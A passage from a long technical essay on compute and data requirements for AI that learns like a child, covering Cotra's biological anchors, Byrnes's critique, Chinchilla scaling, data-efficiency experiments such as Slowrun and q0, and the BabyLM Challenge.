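The lifetime anchor matters most for developmental learners, and its result depends heavily on the inefficiency factor. Cotra gave four reasons for a large one:

- AI systems already needed far more experience than a person. Reading GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.
- A model that needs more operations per second than a brain will probably also be larger and need more data, which raises the total twice.
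- Manufacturing a human artifact tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart.
- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Building these into a machine would take trial and error, or extra learning at the start.

The last reason covers the work of rediscovering what evolution supplied. Cotra did not estimate this large and poorly understood search separately, but included it with other reasons in a single factor she chose by judgment.

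In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes (2021) argues that the factor should be well below 1. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand, that works quite differently from deep neural networks, and that nobody has yet found. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. If they hold, however, we can't infer how much data the new algorithm would need from how much today's models need, and it should need about as much experience as a person.

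He also thinks Cotra counted the inefficiency of machines twice. The 10^15 FLOP/s figure already converts the work of neurons into chip operations. At the efficiency he assumed for existing hardware, a computer doing that many operations would draw about 200 kilowatts, some 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 because artifacts are inefficient would raise this to 200 megawatts without a new reason.

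Without the double counting, the factor would be about 1. Byrnes puts it lower because, as in his pocket calculator example, running an algorithm directly takes far less work than simulating the neurons that run it.

David Schneider-Joseph made a different objection, which the blogger Scott Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The estimate was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, but most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

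Schneider-Joseph's objection concerns a different factor, and it applies only partly to the factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor. The comparison of manufacturing costs has the same weakness, but the figures for GPT-3 and AlphaStar do come from the machine learning of the time. They show how inefficient those particular algorithms were, but can't show how inefficient an undiscovered one would be.

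Cotra had another reason to give the lifetime anchor only 5 percent weight. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, and many companies could have paid for much more. If a lifetime's compute were enough, she argued, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. Byrnes replies that companies can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different questions. The largest training runs of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 500 times Cotra's lifetime figure and came within a factor of two of her adjusted one. This is evidence that a lifetime's compute is not enough with roughly today's algorithms, but it isn't evidence against Byrnes's claim, which is about a different algorithm.

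### The compute in evolution

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation animals perform per second. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. She took nematodes, a group of tiny worms, as typical ancestors. About 10^21 are alive at once, and she assumed each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. At this rate, the largest training runs of 2025 used as much compute as 50 seconds of evolution.

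Shulman and Bostrom (2012) already made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by counting neurons. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, to get 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The low end looks like an error, since even one FLOP/s per neuron would require 10^34 FLOP/s. A year at that rate comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

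An engineer trying to evolve intelligence would not need to repeat all of that. Natural selection also shaped immune systems, digestion and much else. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and luck often decided which animals survived. An engineer could use smaller populations and test directly for learning ability. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the savings, which they said might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^41 FLOP, the remaining computation could be anywhere from 10^36 FLOP, which is infeasible, to 10^16, which one modern chip performs in ten seconds.

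There are also reasons to raise Cotra's figure, which counts only nervous systems. Animals evolved in a world with weather, predators and food, and a computer would have to simulate some of this. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt review the published criticisms. Their table lists 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, and 10^45 for an estimate based on thermodynamics. A learner seems unlikely to need a molecular simulation to grow up in, but Cotra's figure still omits the computation needed to simulate an adequate world.

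### Why our existence is weak evidence

Our existence alone can't tell us how likely intelligence was to evolve. Several writers, including Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, have argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, capable engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this ignores a selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every species that asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. If intelligence is that rare, a replay of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce it.

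Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. The Self-Sampling Assumption holds that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. Every intelligent species finds that it evolved, however hard that was, so on this view our existence is not evidence either way. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more probable, since it would produce observers on far more planets. But the same rule implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they exist, so many people would hesitate to use it to settle a question about biology.

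Those who reject the Self-Indication Assumption can look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Our existence required these abilities to evolve only in our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also developed considerable intelligence independently. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't extraordinarily hard. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which these animals shared, or the step from a clever animal to a human.

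The timing of intelligence on Earth also suggests how hard it was to evolve. Suppose it required several hard steps, each normally taking longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened, they would tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of that period. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a few such steps. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did. The same reasoning implies that probably no more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

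Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. This is only limited reassurance for developmental learners, because whatever lets a child learn language and build on other people's knowledge largely evolved in those last 6 million years, and this kind of model puts no upper limit on how hard a single hard step could be.

### How the forecast turned out

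Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, and estimated that transformative AI would arrive around the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared her assumptions with what happened. He used John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, with growth rates measured by Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
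|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times (implied by the other two) | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, effective compute would grow 600-fold under the forecast and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate. Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress than that. She warned that she had researched this part of her model least. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into the later version, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

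Alexander therefore defends the method but accepts that the date was wrong. He thinks the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled each other out. A model based only on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date.

Other critics reject this partial defence. They argue that if the extreme anchors had no real connection with how intelligence develops, the fact that they cancel out is no reason to trust the ones in the middle. Averaging several methods helps when they measure the same thing with random errors, but not when nobody knows whether any of them measures the right thing. Some also suspect that the conclusion came first, and that a better figure for algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to change other assumptions to keep a respectable date. Alexander finds this unlikely, because Cotra had hardly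 any other research on algorithmic progress to choose from.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that a new paradigm would make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander answers that no new paradigm has arrived. His critics point to models that compute for longer before answering, which brought a burst of progress starting in 2024. Whether that counts as a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined.

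The forecast's record is only limited evidence about developmental learners, because it concerns steady improvement, which Cotra distinguished from a breakthrough that makes an impossible task feasible. If a child-like learner needs such a breakthrough, we can't use years of steady improvement in language models to predict when it will come.

### What the genome encodes

The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have built in. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, the 750 megabytes in Cotra's genome anchor. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 7,500 synapses, so its genome of roughly 100 million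 base pairs would have ample room to list them all.

Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, rather than a wiring plan. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He argues that much of what animals do comes from wiring rules that evolution compressed into the genome, and that AI researchers give learning too much credit. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of its birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. The bottleneck might instead suggest, as Turing hoped, that a child starts with little and that the program for a child's mind is short.

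The size limit is compatible with both views. The innate part is small enough to fit on a memory card, but a short program can still be hard to find. A 128-bit password takes up only 16 bytes, yet guessing it could take more than 10^38 attempts. A search becomes easy when feedback shows that guesses are getting closer. Evolution had that feedback, but a password guesser doesn't. Genome length is also a poor guide to ability. Mice and humans have nearly the same number of base pairs, so whatever sets a child apart from a young mouse must lie in a modest part of the genome.

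Another neuroscientist, Adam Marblestone, has argued that evolution supplied, among other things, a set of goals for learning. On this view, the brain combines powerful general learning with many specific built-in signals of success and failure, which may change as the child grows. An infant who finds faces and voices rewarding will look at people and listen to speech, and her general learning ability can then learn much of the rest from what she sees and hears. Signals like these could take up very little of the genome.

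Evolved rewards could also take a lot of computation to rediscover. A programmer can write a reward for listening to voices in a few lines, but its full effect may appear only when the learner begins to talk. A slightly wrong reward might produce a learner that listens to the same sound for hours. Each test of a reward takes a long stretch of learning, which is the problem behind Cotra's long horizons.

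### Finding the design by trial

Byrnes expects researchers to do most of this search by thinking. In his discussion of the lifetime anchor, he cites his earlier essay comparing the genome to source code, which people can write without evolving it from random text. A small team that understood the principles of the brain's learning algorithm would have only a few choices left to settle by trial. He guesses that this might take one or two full-length training runs and many smaller studies. He gives GPT-3 as a precedent, since he believes it had only one full training run, with its settings extrapolated from smaller models.

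GPT-3 is an encouraging but imperfect example. Smaller versions of the model did the same task less well, so their results could guide the design of the large one. But if a system that learns the way children develop is stopped at age one, it might give no sign that its design will fail at age four.

We can estimate the compute needed for a larger search by assuming that one full childhood takes 10^23 FLOP. This is twenty years at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly above Byrnes's upper bound for the brain.

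| Full childhood runs | Total compute | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^23 FLOP | 1/200 of GPT-4's training |
| 100 | 10^25 FLOP | Half of GPT-4's training |
| 10,000 | 10^27 FLOP | Twice the largest training runs of 2025 |
| 10^18 | 10^41 FLOP | Cotra's figure for evolution |

At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the first three totals would be about six times as large. A leading company could still carry out 100 runs, but 10,000 runs would take twelve times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025.

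The number of design choices that 100 runs can settle depends on whether the choices affect one another. If they don't, researchers can change one thing at a time, and 100 runs are enough to settle 99 yes-or-no choices. If every choice changes the effect of every other, researchers may have to try all the combinations. Then 100 runs cover only six choices, and 10,000 runs cover only thirteen. Thirty such choices have about a billion combinations, and testing them all would take 10^32 FLOP, or 200,000 times the compute of the largest runs of 2025.

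AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP took 14 days, which Byrnes uses as a guide to how fast a childhood might run. At that pace, 100 childhoods one after another would take almost four years and 10,000 would take nearly four centuries, so a large search has to run many at once. Running them in parallel suits a search through a fixed list of combinations better than it suits Byrnes's small team, which would base each new design on the failures of the last.

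## How compute can and cannot replace experience

Children hear far less language than language models are trained on. If extra computation can make up for missing experience, a developer who is short of data needs more hardware. If it can't, a machine that learns from as little as a child does will need a better algorithm.

### Counting words and sensations

Recordings of young children's surroundings suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12, which researchers usually round up to 100 million. Developers trained Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available language models, on about 15 trillion tokens each, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. These token counts are 150,000 to 400,000 times the child's 100 million words, so it hardly matters that a token is usually a little shorter than a word.

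This ratio exaggerates how badly the models learn, because they end up knowing far more facts than any twelve-year-old. A fair comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to reach a twelve-year-old's level, but that is hard to measure because models and children are good at such different things.

The ratio also leaves out everything a child takes in besides words. A child has usually seen, held and dropped a cup many times before learning the word "cup", while a model trained only on text must learn what the word means from the words around it. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. That is over 50 times as much as the 10 trillion tokens of text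 he compared it with, which take up about 20 terabytes at two bytes each.

LeCun's figure for each fibre is probably too high. Measurements on guinea pig retinas, scaled up to the human eye, suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of what he assumed. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second eye might add only a fifth as much information as the first.

| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
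|---|---|---|
| Data per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Contribution of two eyes | 2 × one eye | 1.2 × one eye |
| Total by age 4 | 1,150 terabytes | about 86 terabytes |
| Total by age 12 | about 4,000 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |

At two bytes a token, the training text of recent open models takes up 30 to 80 terabytes. By age twelve, a child's eyes have taken in four to ten times as much raw data. If these figures are roughly right, children learn from a large amount of data, very little of which is text.

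Byrnes has a strong objection to this explanation. He estimates that more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data is visual. Yet people born blind are about as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that need sight, and he says the same of deafblind people. If the quantity of sensory data made human learning efficient, people who lack nearly all of it should learn much less well. He adds that a comparison between models and sighted people should also count the images that many current models train on.

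The objection is a good one against the byte count, but it doesn't show that experience beyond words is unimportant. A deafblind child can still handle objects, move around and learn what happens when she pushes something. These experiences may be the most useful parts of the sensory stream, even though they contribute few of its bytes. Researchers have begun to test this more directly by training models on recordings from cameras that children wore.

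### A formula for what data is worth

The standard way to estimate what a language model gains from more data is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It takes its nickname, Chinchilla, from a model they trained according to their findings. The formula predicts the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen before:

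L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss is usually in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A model with a loss of L nats is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among e^L equally likely tokens, a number that researchers call perplexity. The terms have the following meanings:

- L is the predicted loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Some uncertainty always remains, because nobody can predict exactly how a person will continue a sentence.
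- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, where N is its number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, where D is the number of training tokens.

The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks. With an exponent of 0.35, for example, ten times the data removes a little more than half of the data penalty.

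Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake when they fitted these constants, because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This formula estimates what unlimited hardware would do for a model with a child's supply of words. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, which leaves only E and the data penalty. With 10^8 tokens, D^0.3658 is about 844, so the data penalty is 2085.43 divided by 844, or about 2.47.

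| | 10^8 tokens (a child's words) | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (a large model's text) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.82 nats | 1.82 nats |
| Data penalty | 2.47 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Lowest possible loss | 4.29 nats | 1.85 nats |
| Perplexity | about 73 | about 6 |

According to the formula, a model with a billion parameters trained on 10^8 tokens would have a loss of about 4.64 nats. Making the model infinitely large would reduce the loss by only 0.36 nats, while training it on 15 trillion tokens at its original size would reduce it by 2.44. Bigger computers would therefore help very little when a model is trained this way on only as much text as a child receives.

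The same formula explains why some systems seem to need too much data when they are actually limited by hardware. If the number of parameters, N, is fixed, more data does not reduce the size penalty. The computer in recent Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If driving follows a similar law, Tesla can collect billions of miles of data and still not match the reliability of a larger network. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has a much larger network and about seventeen years of other experience.

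### Why the floor of 4.29 is uncertain

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so 10^8 is fifty times below the smallest amount they tried. At 5 billion tokens, the original and corrected constants both predict a lowest loss of about 2.4 nats and differ by less than 0.01, but at 10^8 tokens the original constants predict 3.85 nats and the corrected ones 4.29. Both sets describe largely the same experiments, which don't show which set is closer to the truth so far outside their range. 15 trillion tokens is also far outside the range, but the data penalty there is so small that an error in it hardly changes the total predicted loss.

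The constant B is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. They also excluded five training runs that the formula fitted badly, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and an unexpectedly high loss. An enormous model trained on very little text is an extreme case of the same kind. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, a child hears about one word for every million parameters.

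*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original Chinchilla advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, but that advice concerns budgets of the kind developers use. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, reports two tests in which the Chinchilla formula's error was larger far outside the range of the data used to fit it than within that range. The error rose from 0.77 to 2.46 in one test and from 2.51 to 9.82 in a harder one.

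A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every training token is new. It describes a model trained once on its text, using the methods of 2022. But a child can think about a conversation again later, and a developer can train a model on the same text many times. The floor is therefore a limit on one way of training, and may be well above the lowest loss that 10^8 tokens allow.

### Reading the same text again

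Until a few years ago, developers usually trained large language models for about one epoch, or one pass through the training data, because fresh text was plentiful. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four epochs work almost as well as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. Repetition therefore reduces the text needed by nearly three quarters without using more compute, since processing one page four times takes as many operations as processing four pages once. Mixing in computer code stretched the supply of text by another factor of two.

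*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives a simplified formula for the value of repeated training data. If each pass is worth a fraction δ less than the one before, k passes over U unique tokens are worth U × (1 − (1 − δ)^k)/δ fresh tokens. If δ were 0.1, for illustration, four passes would be worth 3.4 times the original text, sixteen passes 8.1 times, and infinitely many passes only 10 times. Compute grows in proportion to the number of passes, while the benefit approaches that limit.

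When data is limited, extra compute can even make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. With ordinary training, too many passes over the text made the loss rise again, because the models memorised it instead of learning patterns that also hold in other text. Models that were too large had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

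Kim and colleagues first changed only the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise details. For their largest models, the best value was about thirty times the usual one. With this change, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and a single 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what ordinary training would have achieved with 2.09 times the data.

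They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Models that start from different random settings tend to learn different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This assumes each model read the text 16 times, the number of passes that Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb gives for models of this size.

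The best known figure from this work, a 5.17-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their results and estimated the loss for infinitely many, infinitely large models:

| Training method, 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, at its best | 3.75 nats | none |
| Higher weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 nats | 2.29 times |
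| Ensemble as well, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 nats | 5.17 times |

The experiment behind the 3.75-fold saving used less than a millionth of the compute in the largest training runs of 2025, so a leading company could apply these methods with far more compute. But if the extrapolation is right, it would gain little, because even infinite compute would raise the saving only to about fivefold.

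Kim and colleagues also showed that the finished system need not take much compute to run. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

Kim and colleagues saved the most data when they took an existing language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of it came from better settings that the comparison model did not get, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Still, the result fits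 the example of the teenage driver, in which earlier learning reduces the experience needed for later learning.

### An open competition with a child's supply of text

Slowrun, an open competition that the company Q Labs started in 2026, tests how well compute can replace data when a model gets about as much language as a child does. Every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute or time, and the model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins.

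*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this setting that produces a population of models from a few long training runs. Every two epochs, the program saves a copy of the model and then sharply raises the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters. This pushes the model away from its current solution and towards a different one. After a few rounds, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, the program uses a small set of text kept out of training to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

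The data savings below compare each result with ordinary training in nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. The compute figures are calculated from the model's 1.8 billion parameters. They exclude the compute used to run earlier copies of the model as teachers, which adds as much as a third.

| Method | Epochs in total | Loss | Data saving | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
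| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 nats | about 10 times | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |
| q0 | about 56 | 3.048 nats | about 10 times | 6 × 10^19 FLOP |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 nats | about 12 times | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 nats | about 12.9 times | 10^21 FLOP |

All of these losses are far below the floor of 4.29 nats. The comparison is rough because loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. But a gap of 1.3 nats is large, and it suggests that the Chinchilla floor reflects training methods more than what 100 million tokens contain.

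The table also shows roughly how much compute it takes to replace data. Reading 12.9 times as much text once would take 12.9 epochs' worth of compute with a model of the same size. The longest run used 960 epochs' worth, or about 74 times as much. The amount needed depends heavily on the algorithm, since q0 reached the tenfold data saving with less than a quarter of the compute that separate models needed. It also rises steeply as the saving grows. Going from 256 to 960 epochs almost quadrupled the compute but raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

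At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a twelve-year-old's brain has performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 × 10^15 for every word heard. The longest Slowrun experiment used about 10^13 per token, some 400 times less. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, so the per-word figure overstates the compute a child uses to learn it. But a large company could easily use as much compute as a child's brain to train a model on as many words as a child hears, since 4 × 10^23 FLOP is about a fiftieth of what GPT-4's training took. With the methods in the table, the extra compute would improve the model little.

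### Making new training data

Another way to turn compute into data is to have a model write new training text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) notes that ordinary training treats documents as unrelated, although many of them discuss the same idea. Its method, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes, has three steps. First, a program finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. A model then learns to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, that model writes a new related document for each one in the collection.

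The experiments used models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. Adding the new documents worked better than repeating the old ones, and produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that twenty times as much real text would have given. This figure is a share of the improvement, not a factor by which the method reduces the need for real text. The training runs were equally long, so the extra compute went into finding the pairs, training the writing model and producing the new documents. If the writing model is as large as the model being trained, producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so each synthetic token takes about a third more compute than a real one.

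The new documents still come from human text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried data with no human content. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its value based on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 12 by 12 grids with ten possible cell values, and set the rule for each grid with a small, random neural network. They removed overly simple sequences by keeping only those that a standard file-compression program could not shrink below half their size. They then trained a language model to predict how the grids would change. To do this well, the model had to infer each grid's rule from the sequence so far, a skill that might also help with language.

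Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of such grids and then on ordinary text. In their main results, these models reportedly had up to 6 percent lower perplexity than models trained without the grids. They also matched those models with 1.3 to 1.6 times less training. The grids added less than 2 percent to the compute for a run on 9 billion tokens of text. Practice on the grids also worked better than practice on ten times as many tokens of real text. This looked like a gain in both data and compute.

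The advantage of the grids has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and at first found a similar gain of 5.4 percent. They then changed the size of the random numbers that the model's token representations start with. That change alone improved the model without grids by 9 percent, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. They also found that earlier studies had put real text at a disadvantage by restarting training in the middle even when both halves used real text. In their own tests, part of this restart made the results worse.

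Stern and colleagues next tested how best to use a fixed compute budget. With 100 million tokens of real text and 10^18 FLOP, using the whole budget for repeated passes over the real text led to a lower loss than using any of it for grids or other artificial data. Artificial data helped only when training on it used extra compute and real text was very scarce, at 50 or 100 million tokens. The benefit disappeared at a billion tokens.

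That exception matters because 50 to 100 million tokens is about what a child hears. Some practice in finding patterns before any language training does seem to help a learner that gets only as many words as a child. But the effect was small, and the models quickly lost their skill with the artificial data once they moved on to real text. Mixing in a little artificial data throughout training prevented this loss but did not clearly improve their language. Stern and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues' had up to 3 billion, so larger models could still give different results.

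### Whether better data efficiency has to cost compute

One interpretation is that matching human sample efficiency will mostly take more compute, not a great discovery. On this view, much of the difference between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. A new network has to learn what objects are while it learns a task, but a person already knows. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over twenty when the experimenters disguised its ladders, enemies and other objects. Trained language models also benefit from prior knowledge, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once.

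Supporters of this view attribute the rest of the difference to several things that use computation. The brain is larger than today's models. It can learn more from each experience by going over it again, and it probably learns partly from imagined events. Evolution has also given it useful rewards, which developers would have to search for. Once the easy improvements that save both data and compute run out, each further saving in data will require extra computation. If so, Byrnes is wrong to expect that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, and the true requirement is probably at least a thousand times higher.

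The experiments support part of this argument. Using ensembles and training for hundreds of epochs saved data but took a lot of compute. But some of the best improvements, such as higher weight decay and better starting values, needed almost no extra compute, and q0 achieved an existing saving with much less. Lee and colleagues' grids had seemed a good example of an easy improvement in both data and compute, but Stern and colleagues' results have largely undermined that example.

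A larger network may well be necessary for learning as a child does, but it doesn't seem to be enough with today's training methods. If each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the brain is about 15 times as large as a model with 10 trillion parameters, a rumoured size for one of the largest current models. In the Chinchilla formula, this difference lowers the loss by less than 0.01 nats, because the penalty for limited size is already almost zero. The formula is unreliable at this scale, but Kim and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. With proper weight decay, larger models improved faster than the formula predicts, but the loss curve still levelled off at 3.43 nats.

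Byrnes's main reply is that repetition and imagined practice do not explain why people learn so much from so little experience, though he accepts that they are useful to a developer with plenty of compute and little data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, for 40 million games by his figure. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games against the outside world to learn the rules and could play the rest inside its own model of the game, he would find that interesting, but he would still count the 40 million games as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person who plays chess in her head, or thinks back to something embarrassing, mostly stops paying attention to her surroundings, so for people mental practice replaces new experience instead of multiplying it.

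The length of a day supports Byrnes. A child is awake for most of it, so even if she replayed her waking hours at normal speed throughout her sleep, she could not get through them once. The longest Slowrun experiment went over its text 960 times. The brain could come closer to that only if it replayed or imagined events much faster than they happen, without the child noticing. Some people who favour the compute explanation think this is likely, but Byrnes does not.

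He also proposes a fair comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then thirty hours of driving lessons. He argues that if any existing algorithm could become a competent driver this way, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have done. One defender of the compute explanation answers that the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer. This defender gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still hundreds of times more than the teenager gets. The same defender agrees that some ideas are missing for learning the way a person does, and expects them to need more compute once somebody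 finds them.

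## Models trained on what a child hears and sees

The web text in Slowrun matches only the quantity of language a child hears. Other researchers have also tried to match the content, using transcripts of everyday speech and video from cameras worn on children's heads. When competing models learn from the same limited data, a better result has to come from a better algorithm or more compute.

### The BabyLM Challenge

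BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train a language model on no more words than a child hears. Its Strict track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age twelve. Its Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, for which the organisers collected film subtitles, conversations, children's books and encyclopedia articles. Only 5 percent of this text was speech to children. For the second round, the organisers raised the share of conversation with children to 29 percent and let entrants use their own text within the word limit.

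Four tests matter most:

- BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. A model is right when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.
- GLUE covers language understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Models this small do little better than chance at first, so they get extra training on labelled examples.
- MSGS shows which rule a model picks up when two rules fit its training examples equally well, such as "the sentence contains an adjective" and "the sentence contains the word 'the'". A high score means that the model favours grammatical rules over superficial ones.
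- EWoK, which the organisers added in 2024, covers basic knowledge of the world.

Teams entered 162 models in 2023, and one called ELC-BERT won both tracks. Its total score was higher than that of Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on about 20,000 times as much text.

| Test | Share of total | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50%, with its supplement | 0.85 | 0.84 |
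| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Total | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's overall score is 0.03 higher than Llama 2's only because of MSGS, which adds 0.04 to the difference. Llama 2 is slightly ahead on the other tests combined, so the result doesn't mean that 100 million words can produce a model as capable as Llama 2. The two are about level on grammar, however, and the best entry came within about 3 points of human performance on BLiMP.

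### Better designs or longer training

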